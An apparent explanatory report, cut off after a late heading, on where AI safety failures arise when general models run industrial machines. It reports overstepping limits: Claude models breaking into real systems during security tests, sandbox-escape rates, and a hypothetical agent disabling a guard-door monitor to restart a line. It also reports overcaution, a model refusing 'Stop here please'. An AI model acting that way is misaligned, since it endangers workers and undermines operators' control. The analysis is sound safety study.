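# Where AI Safety Failures Arise in Industrial Deployments

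## How a general model becomes part of an industrial machine

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that one company supplies for many different uses, from helping a student with an essay to helping a factory with its machines. On its own, the model takes in text, images or sensor readings and returns text, numbers or commands, but it can't move anything physical. Before it can do industrial work, somebody has to give it instructions, connect it to data and other software, and perhaps give it control of a machine. The model and everything added to it make up an AI system.

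Because sites differ, one model can be part of thousands of systems that have little else in common. When one of these systems injures somebody, the cause may be the model, what the site built around it, or a poor fit between the two. Specialists disagree about where to look first.

### Computers that run physical equipment

Factories, power stations and waterworks run on operational technology (OT). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, follows the US standards institute NIST in defining OT as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". This includes fire control and building management systems as well as production-line equipment.

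Engineers often describe a plant's computer systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. Level 0 holds the sensors and the actuators, such as motors and valves. Level 1 holds the local controllers, many of them programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment many times a second. Level 2 is the supervisory software and screens for one line or process. Level 3 covers the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are business IT. According to CISA, machine learning at levels 0 to 3 typically consists of predictive models that do narrow jobs, such as spotting an odd vibration. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically sit at levels 4 and 5, sometimes working on data exported from the plant.

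The effect of a wrong output depends on the level at which it occurs. Someone reading a wrong answer on an office screen may doubt or ignore it. At level 1, however, the output can be a valve position, which the equipment acts on immediately, and correcting it later does not recover liquid that has already left the tank. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can grow before staff notice them.

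Timing also matters more in a control loop than in a chat window, because an answer that comes two seconds late may be useless or harmful. Engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. The models also sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. For these reasons, CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and advises plants to keep the ability to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

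### Who supplies what, and who can see it

Few plants build their own AI. In 2024 about 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI software and 3% used technology from outside developers, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a study by the intergovernmental economic organisation. Just over 4% had adapted commercial or open-source software themselves, and under 2% had developed AI in-house. (The groups overlap.)

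A general-purpose model therefore usually passes through several organizations before it is used in a machine. The model developer trains it. A software vendor turns it into a product by writing its standing instructions and deciding which tools and data it can access. The integrator, which may be a specialist firm, a machine maker or the plant itself, builds that product into a particular machine or process. The operator is the firm that runs the resulting system day to day. One company can fill two of these roles, and the law has its own names for some of them.

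| Role | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, its own test results, sometimes the requests customers send | The model itself, and the release and retirement of versions |
| Software vendor | How the model behaves inside the product, and complaints from many customers | Instructions, connected tools, default limits, the choice of model |
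| Integrator | The machine, the layout and the neighbouring equipment, mostly during installation | Sensors, wiring, speed limits, guarding, site settings |
| Operator | Daily running, near misses, shortcuts that staff take | Loads, lighting, staffing, maintenance, and AI features if the product allows it |

In this chain, knowledge of the site and control over the model belong to different parties. The developer can change the model but may never learn that it is being used to stack boxes. The operator, who knows that the afternoon shift props the gate open, can at most switch the model off.

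CISA gives operators a list of things to demand from vendors that they may not get otherwise. Vendors should explain how AI is embedded in the product and where the model runs, provide a software bill of materials (an ingredients list for software), and notify operators when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also be able to turn AI features on and off. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a plant may acquire a model through a routine equipment purchase. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

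Robot makers already work with a split of this sort. ISO (2025) publishes its safety requirements for industrial robots in two parts. ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". ISO 10218-2 covers how an integrator builds it into a working cell with a gripper, other machines and a task, and how the cell is commissioned (tested and adjusted on site before normal operation), used, maintained and disposed of. No one can fully assess the safety of a robot arm before it has a gripper, a load and surroundings. Much the same seems true of a model, but the standards for AI are less developed. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT.

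### Four uses, from the help desk to the robot

Industrial uses of a general model differ in how many steps lie between its output and a physical movement.

Answering maintenance questions leaves the most steps between a model's output and a physical action. A technician types in a fault code and asks what to check, and the model drafts an answer from manuals and old repair records. A trained person then has to read the answer, accept it and act on it before it has any physical effect. The answer can still lead to an injury, for example if it omits the step of isolating the power. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against something independent, such as a voltage reading, a temperature sensor or their own senses.

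Writing control code brings the model a step closer to the machine. The OECD lists software for control systems and embedded devices among the things generative AI could produce for manufacturers. An engineer might ask for a PLC program that runs a conveyor, then review the draft, test it and load it. The model plays no part after that, which is an advantage because anyone can inspect the code and it does not vary from day to day as a model's answers can. But a mistake that the engineer misses stays in the machine. If the program lets the conveyor restart by itself after a power cut, it will do so after every power cut until somebody finds the line responsible. A bolder arrangement is to let the AI update control logic while the plant runs, for which CISA wants safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or other points at which a person can intervene.

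In a control room, the model might read live temperatures and flows and recommend cutting the feed to a reactor. The supervisor, the person on site who watches the system and can step in, makes the decision, perhaps within a minute and with several alarms sounding. CISA warns that false alarms add to the supervisor's mental load and distract from real ones. It also warns that supervisors who rely heavily on the AI may miss what it misses and lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

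When the model directs a robot, its output controls the movement directly or almost directly, and nobody reads it first. The OECD describes uses such as picking parts from a bin by camera and avoiding collisions with people who share the workspace. The obstacles it reports include safety certification, delays in real-time decisions and the unpredictability of people.

This ordering is by closeness, and more distant uses can cause worse harm than closer ones. Bad advice in a chemical plant's control room could endanger a neighbourhood, while a small robot arm might only bruise a hand.

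### How common these systems are

Official figures show AI spreading quickly through European business, though little of it is near moving machinery. Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on data from the EU statistics office Eurostat, reports that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, with electricity and utility companies at 34%. Manufacturers lagged behind, at 10.6% in 2024 according to the OECD, which also uses Eurostat data. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) quotes a Eurostat figure of 17.3% for the same year. Both cannot be right, and 17.3% is more likely the 2025 figure.

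Most of this AI handles words and office work. Only 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI in production processes in 2024, although the share reached 10.7% in petroleum refining, where accidents can be very large. The most common application was analysing written text, at 4.6%, and 3.5% used AI to generate language. Only 1.5% had machines that move based on their own observations, a category that includes robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The parent report, the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many deployments in the sectors it studied are narrow or still pilots.

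These numbers depend heavily on survey wording. The European Central Bank found in June 2026 that 70% of the euro-area firms it surveyed used AI, but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*.

Robots are far easier to count. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 tally. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 more in 2026. Following ISO, it counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes. The definition doesn't require AI, so a robot that has repeated the same welding path since 2012 still counts.

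It is unknown how many of the 5 million run on a general-purpose model. The federation's headline count does not separate them, and Eurostat sorts AI by what it does rather than by the kind of model it uses. The 1.5% figure gives a rough ceiling for EU manufacturers in 2024, since it would include firms with a robot directed by a general model along with firms using older and narrower systems. The share has probably risen since then, from a very low level.

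### One model, 2,000 palletising robots

In an invented example, a general-purpose model helps control a palletising robot, which stacks goods on pallets, usually at the end of a production line. The model does three jobs that used to need separate software. It identifies the next box and its position from camera images, plans where on the pallet the box should go, and directs the arm by sending a series of target positions to the robot's own controller, which drives the motors. The arm is fixed to the floor inside a fence, and a laser scanner can stop it independently of the model.

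The model developer trained a general model, and a software vendor packaged it for palletising. A few dozen integrators have installed the package at 2,000 plants, where conditions differ. One plant stacks cardboard cartons under steady lighting. Another stacks drinks wrapped in shiny plastic film beside a loading door, where low sun causes glare in the camera's view on winter afternoons. A flour mill stacks 25-kilogram sacks that sag when the robot arm lifts them. At a fruit packer, the robot cell is right next to a walkway, and half the staff are new each summer.

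If each plant moves 5,000 items a day, the robots together make ten million picks a day. An error that occurs once in a million picks would then happen about ten times a day across the fleet. A single plant would see it roughly once in 200 working days and might well dismiss it as bad luck. The vendor could spot the pattern, but only if the plants report the errors.

### Reliability, faults, hazards and harm

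A reliable system keeps doing its job, while a safe one does not hurt people or damage things. A palletiser that stacks 5,000 boxes a day for a year without stopping is very reliable, but it is dangerous if it also keeps going when a cleaner reaches in for a torn carton. One that halts at every passing shadow is unreliable but quite safe for the cleaner.

People who buy equipment tend to measure the first quality. CISA describes a fictional AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator, with three measures of success: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk CISA names in this example is that the plant might replace parts too early. It doesn't mention that the system could miss a failure and the generator could break up while someone is standing next to it.

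A fault is something wrong in a component, such as a film of grease on the palletiser's camera. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as the arm swinging at full speed with a person within reach. Harm is the resulting injury, such as a broken wrist. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Grease on the lens creates no hazard if it only makes the arm drop a box inside an empty cell, and a hazard ends without harm if the person steps back in time.

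Hazards can also arise without any fault. When the robot is installed at the fruit packer, the integrator aims the scanner at the side of the cell where people work. A year later, the plant puts a wrapping machine on the other side, and staff begin leaning over the low fence there to free snagged film. The model sends the arm along that side because it chooses the shortest route, as the vendor intended. The camera, model, controller and scanner all meet their specifications, so an inspector who tested each one separately would pass them all.

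## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

At the fruit packer, the arm could hit somebody even if every part of the robot cell passed inspection. Some specialists conclude from cases like this that the phrase "a safe model" means nothing. Others think that goes too far, since thousands of sites receive the same model and somebody has to be responsible for how it behaves. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because people are answering different questions.

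### A valve has no safety of its own

The systems argument is older than today's AI. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) distinguishes reliability, which an engineer can measure on a single valve, from safety, which depends on what the valve connects to. On this view, calling a valve safe is meaningless without describing the plant around it. Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it exists only in the whole system, just as an apple has a shape that its cells lack.

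NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander without any part failing. When the lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as those legs normally did. The software, following its specification, treated the signal as touchdown and switched off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The designers had missed how the legs would affect the software. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because both already met their requirements.

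Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the states that must not occur, work out which constraints rule them out, and check that something enforces each constraint. In one chemical reactor, the essential constraint linked the positions of the catalyst valve and the water valve, so nobody could have found it by studying either valve alone. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a means of acting, an accurate picture of the process, and observations to keep that picture up to date. The fruit packer's robot cell lacks the observations, and a more reliable scanner pointing the same way would not provide them.

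In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) rejects the idea of a root cause and argues that investigators should ask why the whole system of controls, including managers and procedures, allowed the loss to happen.

Some robot engineers already work this way, using Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Negri (2026) gives a practical reason in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a proposal from Amazon Robotics: classical safety standards assume that designers fully specify a machine's behaviour in advance, which nobody can do for a trained model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends STPA to loss of control over AI systems.

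One weakness of the comparison with a valve is that a general-purpose model's reliability depends much more on where it is used. Leveson concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can alter a component's reliability, but treats this as a minor complication. The same model might identify cartons almost perfectly but make several times as many errors on shiny film in low sun, so nobody can state even its error rate without specifying the conditions of use.

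### "Safe general-purpose AI" as a contradiction in terms

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies the systems argument to AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. Dobbe argues that safety requirements come from a particular setting, and that engineers translate them into requirements for each part of the system. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so on this argument engineers have no safety requirements to translate, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

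High reliability doesn't make a system safe. Dobbe points out that an accurate face recognition system does its worst damage when a persecutor uses it, because it identifies people correctly.

Dobbe suggests that many safety-critical sites should avoid general-purpose AI and build something simpler. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the oxymoron, because a small vision model built only for palletising has no safety in isolation either. The advice needs a further premise, which Dobbe takes from Leveson and calls the curse of flexibility: software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so people build things that nobody understands, and large AI models are the extreme case. If developers came to understand how their models work, the case for simpler ones would weaken, but the oxymoron would still hold.

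Engineers also sell parts before they know where the parts will go. The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that this approach is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor per wheel, fit one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

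The three York researchers use "upstream" for the safety work that developers do on a model in general and "downstream" for the analysis of a finished system in its setting. Their example is a humanoid robot, which in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its contact force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

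McDermid and colleagues still see value in upstream work, both in its own right and as a contribution to downstream safety. They suggest that developers could describe the general ways their models go wrong, such as doing worse when conditions differ from the training data, and engineers downstream could work out what each would mean in a given place. For a self-driving car, the engineers would ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that matter. At the flour mill, the integrator would ask how the arm would handle a sagging sack if its model had learned mainly from stiff boxes. The researchers admit that this scheme is still speculative, but it is the most useful proposal in the debate for an integrator because it gives the developer something specific to hand over.

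### What the model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave this debate its best-known slogan. The article is mainly about deliberate misuse. They observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email asking somebody to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any email. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

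People sometimes apply the slogan more broadly than Narayanan and Kapoor did. They think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, and they allow exceptions even for misuse, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful regardless of how it is used.

Unlike a phisher, who hides the context on purpose, the integrator at the fruit packer would willingly give the model a second camera and a map of the walkway. Missing context at a plant is therefore partly a design defect that somebody can repair. However, the integrator could not have supplied information about what changed a year later.

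An engineer can also make some of the model's failings irrelevant by restricting its outputs. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", whatever model is inside. Software on a palletiser could similarly accept only target positions inside the cell. This would help less, because the robot could still move to a permitted position where somebody is standing.

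### Replies in defence of the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) responds directly to the slogan, arguing that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. This shifts the question slightly, from what safety is to where people should work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of Cullen's argument, since they do not consider testing and training models useless.

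A law teacher commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology (the newsletter's later name) objected that governments regulate aircraft and drugs to be safe in ordinary use, even though anyone can misuse them. This objection fits factories better, because technicians and machine operators mostly use equipment for its intended purpose, perhaps a little carelessly, so the properties of the product matter a good deal for them.

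Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to treating AI as a product and questions the assumption that harm arises mainly after release. Harm before release is a serious concern with very powerful AI, but it has little bearing on a palletiser, which cannot hurt anyone until someone installs it.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the question from the regulator's side. Developers test a model before release, but users then add computing time, tools, restricted data or a robot body, and the combination can do things that the developer never tested. In a robot, a false output can become a physical danger. Most of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and an argument that spreads responsibility along the supply chain suits a company that sells models. However, they still want controls on the model, with others added,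 and do not use the argument to excuse developers.

In 2026 a cybersecurity practitioner coined the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the mistaken belief that safety is finished where the product is made. The supporting examples come from older industries. Airlines need their own safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, and American banks have to check the financial models they buy. These examples show that operators need expertise, but not that makers matter less, since aviation regulators also examine an aircraft's design before any airline may fly it.

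The same writer concedes that if a model could help someone create a pandemic or disable infrastructure, the developer's controls would have to hold, because no later safeguard could undo the damage. This matters to industry too, because an attacker could use a model against a waterworks that has never installed any AI, and careful integration at the sites that do use the model would not protect that waterworks.

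### Two sites with the same model

Some simple arithmetic shows why neither side can win outright. For one site, the expected harm in a year is

d × p × (1 − c) × s

where d is the number of risky situations in a year, p is the chance that the model makes an error in one of them, c is the chance that the rest of the system catches the error, and s is the average harm from an uncaught error. "The rest of the system" includes speed limits, scanners and the supervisor.

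Two hypothetical sites, A and B, run the same model and each face 1,000 risky situations a year. Site A has steady lighting and good protective equipment. Site B has glare, a badly placed scanner and a supervisor with too many other duties.

| Case | p | c | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Site B | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Site B after improving its checks | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
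| Site A after halving p | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Site B after halving p | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Site A would average one uncaught error a century, and site B about one every five months. Better checks at site B would cut its rate by a factor of 50 but wouldn't change site A's. A better model that halved p would lower both rates, but site B would still have more than one uncaught error a year.

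No single share of the harm at site B can be attributed to the model, because the factors multiply. A perfect model would remove all the harm, and so would perfect checks, so by that test each is responsible for 100% of it. Comparing the two sites doesn't give a single share either. Site B has 2.49 more uncaught errors a year than site A. If we start from site A's figures and raise p before lowering c, the change in p adds 0.04 errors a year, less than 2% of the gap. If we lower c first, the same change in p adds 2, about 80% of the gap. Both calculations are correct. The value of p also depends partly on the conditions of use, since glare made it five times higher here.

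The factors can also influence each other. *The AI Safety Paradox*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, warns that laboratories may make deployment conditions less safe by concentrating on individual models. At a plant, this could happen if a supervisor who rarely sees an error comes to trust the model and stops looking closely. If a new version halves p at site A but c then falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the site will have 0.01 uncaught errors a year, the same as before the new version.

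These figures don't show whether a site is safe enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue in the context of military AI that judging this requires a stated use and a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. They cite the limits the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power, which were at most about one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target 10,000 times lower. Suppose one uncaught error in a hundred kills the person working next to the robot. That person's yearly risk is then 1 in 10,000 at site A, which is Starr's upper limit. At site B it is 1 in 40, and even after the improved checks it is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

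Leveson distrusts this kind of calculation and finds attempts to extend it to software and management disappointing. The objection is reasonable, since few real plants could estimate p or c reliably. But whatever the values of p and c, the point about shares holds whenever an accident requires both an error and a failure to catch it.

### Four questions that get mixed up

The question "Is it the model or the site?" combines four questions: where a fault begins, what makes sites differ, where a remedy works best, and what can go wrong at every site at once. The answers can differ even for a single palletiser.

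If a vision model mistakes glare on plastic film for the edge of a box, the fault may have begun with the developer, whose training images included no film, or with an integrator who ignored the vendor's instructions and pointed the camera at the door. Investigators can often find out which, and incident counts are meant to total such findings. Leveson would object to stopping there, because failures can occur without a faulty part, as in the fruit packer example. The phishing example has no faulty part either, since the model did what the user asked. Still, a developer deciding what to put in the next round of training needs to know which errors began in the last one.

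The systems view is strongest when it explains differences between sites. If two plants run the same model and one has 250 times as many uncaught errors, something at the plants must be part of the cause. Dobbe and McDermid and colleagues are right that nobody could have predicted the gap from the model alone. But comparing sites cannot reveal what they have in common, so a researcher looking only at differences would miss a model that did equally badly everywhere.

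The best place for a remedy depends on how many bad sites there are and whether anyone can find them. Among 2,000 plants like sites A and B, if at least nine are bad, improving the checks at all the bad ones prevents more errors than halving p everywhere. That favours Snover, and it would be decisive if somebody had a list of the bad sites, but often nobody does. A better model also reaches plants that report nothing and have no safety engineer, which is a good reason to side with Cullen. However, moving a scanner may take an afternoon, while retraining a model may take months and introduce new errors.

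Arguments about local context help least with the danger of every site failing at once. Goemans and colleagues warn of monoculture, in which a few models become so common that a subtle flaw in one turns up everywhere. McDermid and colleagues add that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so a plant that uses one AI to check another may have less protection than its operators think. An integrator can prepare a single site for a bad update but can't see the other 1,999. The formula doesn't capture this danger either, because it gives only averages. Two thousand plants like site A would average 20 uncaught errors a year in total, whether those errors came weeks apart or all on the same morning.

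## Failures that begin in the model

An engineer can test whether a model contributed to an error by swapping in a different model and keeping the camera, wiring, instructions and task the same. If the error goes away, the first model contributed to it. Accident investigators can seldom do this, but laboratories do so routinely, and their results are the best evidence of what the model adds to the danger.

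A failure begins in the model if the model receives correct data and clear instructions, everything connected to it works, and its output is still wrong, late or missing. On the palletiser, the model calculates a target position from a sharp camera image and its instructions. It does this through billions of multiplications, using factors that the developer set during training to make the outputs resemble good ones. No step compares the position with the actual box. A wrong position has the same format as a right one, so the robot's controller carries out both equally well.

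### Changing only the model

The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, such as tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and repeats each task 30 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). XDOF spread the attempts over six stations of the same type to even out differences in hardware, so the new model probably explains most of the gain. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

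Google DeepMind found even larger gains on single tasks when it compared Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier model. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

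*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, compared language models on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks five times each, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then tried every task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

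Success varied even more between tasks than between models. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart at the end of a conveyor every time. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. An average of 61% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job in a plant.

How a model is connected to a robot can affect performance as much as which model is used. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests in which two models chose from a menu of ready-made movements based on written descriptions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time and the other model, Jev, never did. When Astra instead steered the same robot from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team likewise found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's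 joints directly, but can finish real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already been trained. Swapping models therefore measures the model's contribution only for the connection tested. With a different connection, the gap between Astra and Jev might be much wider or disappear.

### Misreading a scene

Suppose a technician in pale overalls bends down behind a pallet of pale sacks at the flour mill. The picture is sharp, but the model mistakes the technician's back for another sack and sends the arm towards it. The training images may have included thousands of sacks and hardly anyone bending down, which would make "sack" the better guess based on its training.

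Robot models can be sensitive to changes that a person would barely notice. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) took simulated tasks that leading vision-language-action models did well and varied seven conditions, including the lighting, the camera position, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera position or starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A palletiser with this flaw would do well in a demonstration, where the instruction always fits the scene, but might go on stacking after somebody changed the instruction to "leave the torn carton".

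Those models are now more than a year old. In the robot ranking of Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. It is unclear whether these general models share the weakness. Artificial Analysis changed the room, lighting, layout and task details all together from scene to scene, so its results can't show which change caused a failure. An integrator would want to know the effect of each change separately. At the plant that stacks drinks, for example, the camera stays fixed while the light changes every afternoon.

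A model can also lose track of a scene it read correctly a moment earlier. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), an appraisal of language models in vehicles, points out that developers did not design these models to follow a continuous situation, so it is uncertain whether a model's picture of the world at one moment carries over to the next. If the technician at the mill steps behind the stack, the next image shows nobody, and a model that plans from that image alone will plan as if nobody were there.

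### Inventing a fact

A technician asks a maintenance assistant how tightly to fasten the bolts on a steam valve. The assistant can search the manuals for every valve in the plant except that one. It answers "85 newton metres" in the same confident style as its correct answers. The right figure is 140, and the joint leaks when the line reaches full pressure.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. After a question about bolt tightness, a number followed by a unit is a very likely continuation, whether or not the right number was in the training data. Training can reinforce this guessing if graders give a lucky guess some credit and "I don't know" none. Researchers disagree about how far the problem can be fixed. Feakins and colleagues cite some who study how to manage it and others who consider it inherent in how language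 models work.

The search tool worked properly in this example, since there was no manual for it to find. If it had returned the manual for a different valve, the error would have begun in the data feed. The technician would see a wrong number either way, but the two errors need different remedies. A rule that blocks any figure missing from the retrieved documents would stop the invented 85 but not a figure from the wrong manual.

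### Answering too late

A model's answer describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture, so even a correct answer can be out of date when it arrives. If a conveyor moves at half a metre per second and the model takes three seconds to answer, a box on the conveyor will have moved 1.5 metres by the time the arm receives the target position.

Feakins and colleagues measured such delays in Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. A program called Whisper transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses an action, and other software turns that action into a vehicle command. The researchers ran the system in a test environment with four language models in turn, using 30 spoken commands, ten each for highway driving, intersections and parking.

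The table below gives the delays between the spoken command and the vehicle command. The last column applies the longest delay to a hypothetical driverless warehouse truck moving at 1.5 metres per second.

| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance the truck covers in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 7 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 7 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 8 m |
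| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 158 m |

Even with GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay, the truck would travel 2.7 metres before braking. The longest delay matters more for safety than the average, because a person may step out when the model is slow.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. This often improves answers to hard questions, but it adds a delay that is hard to predict. Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their concern about unpredictable delays is reasonable, but they have too little evidence to rule out all reasoning models. They measured one in a single configuration and gave up on a second because it was too slow to test.

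Newer models have not eliminated delay. Toropov had to adjust for it when GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in 2026. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on letting language models operate robots, attributes the delay to both slow model thinking and limited internet speeds. A faster model would not shorten the part caused by the internet connection. A plant could avoid that part by running a smaller model on its own computers, though the smaller model might make more errors.

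### Misjudging what an instruction permits

In one Talk2Drive test, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose to stop.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes makes them refuse harmless or even urgent ones. In a control room, a supervisor might ask a model to drain an overheating tank into the emergency basin, and the model might refuse because releasing chemicals resembles pollution. Feakins and colleagues treat such refusals as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, defines as behaviour that fits human values and what people intend the system to do.

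GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers present the refusal as proof that such failures exist, without estimating how common they are. Their comparison also changed more than the model. Somebody spoke the commands again for each model, so Whisper's transcripts differed. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 received an empty transcript and chose to change lanes to the left. That failure began in the speech software, although a better-designed system would have asked the driver to repeat the command. Whisper had no notable trouble with "Stop here please", so the refusal seems to come from the model.

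The paper also reports how often each model's answer matched that of a simple keyword rule, from 57% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 70% for GPT-5.2. These percentages don't measure accuracy. The rule maps "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left, so a model whose answer differed may have been right.

A model can also do more than the instruction allows. Suppose plant staff tell a maintenance agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions with software tools, to clear a fault and get the line running. The agent finds that an open guard door is keeping the line stopped, so it changes the door's monitoring setting and the line starts. Nobody told the agent to leave that setting alone, because every human technician on the site would have known not to change it.

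### Security tests that reached real systems

AI models have already overstepped their permissions outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. They came across evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this conduct misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment.

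Each break-in needed both causes, because the same conduct would have harmed nobody outside the test if the connection had been closed, and models that gave the evidence proper weight would have stopped even with it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written when the company knew of only three of the cases, attributed the break-ins to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, which favours a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions, and the absence of those safeguards may have been a third necessary cause.

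The models were not responsible for the false statement about a simulation, which makes their conduct easier to understand. In a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions, so closing accidental connections would not be enough to prevent such actions. The choice of model also matters. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

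Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a batch containing the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and came to light more than six months later. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The break-ins therefore look rare, but to calculate a rate, we would need to know how many of those runs gave a model the chance to break into a real system.

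Something similar could happen when a plant tests a control agent. An integrator runs the agent on a simulated waterworks and tells it that nothing is real, but a forgotten network link connects one of the simulated pumps to an actual pump. That pump's readings drift with the weather, unlike any others in the simulation. If the agent ignores this sign that the pump may be real and runs it dry to see what happens, the integrator's link and the agent's conduct both contribute to the damage.

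### Leaving out that part of the task failed

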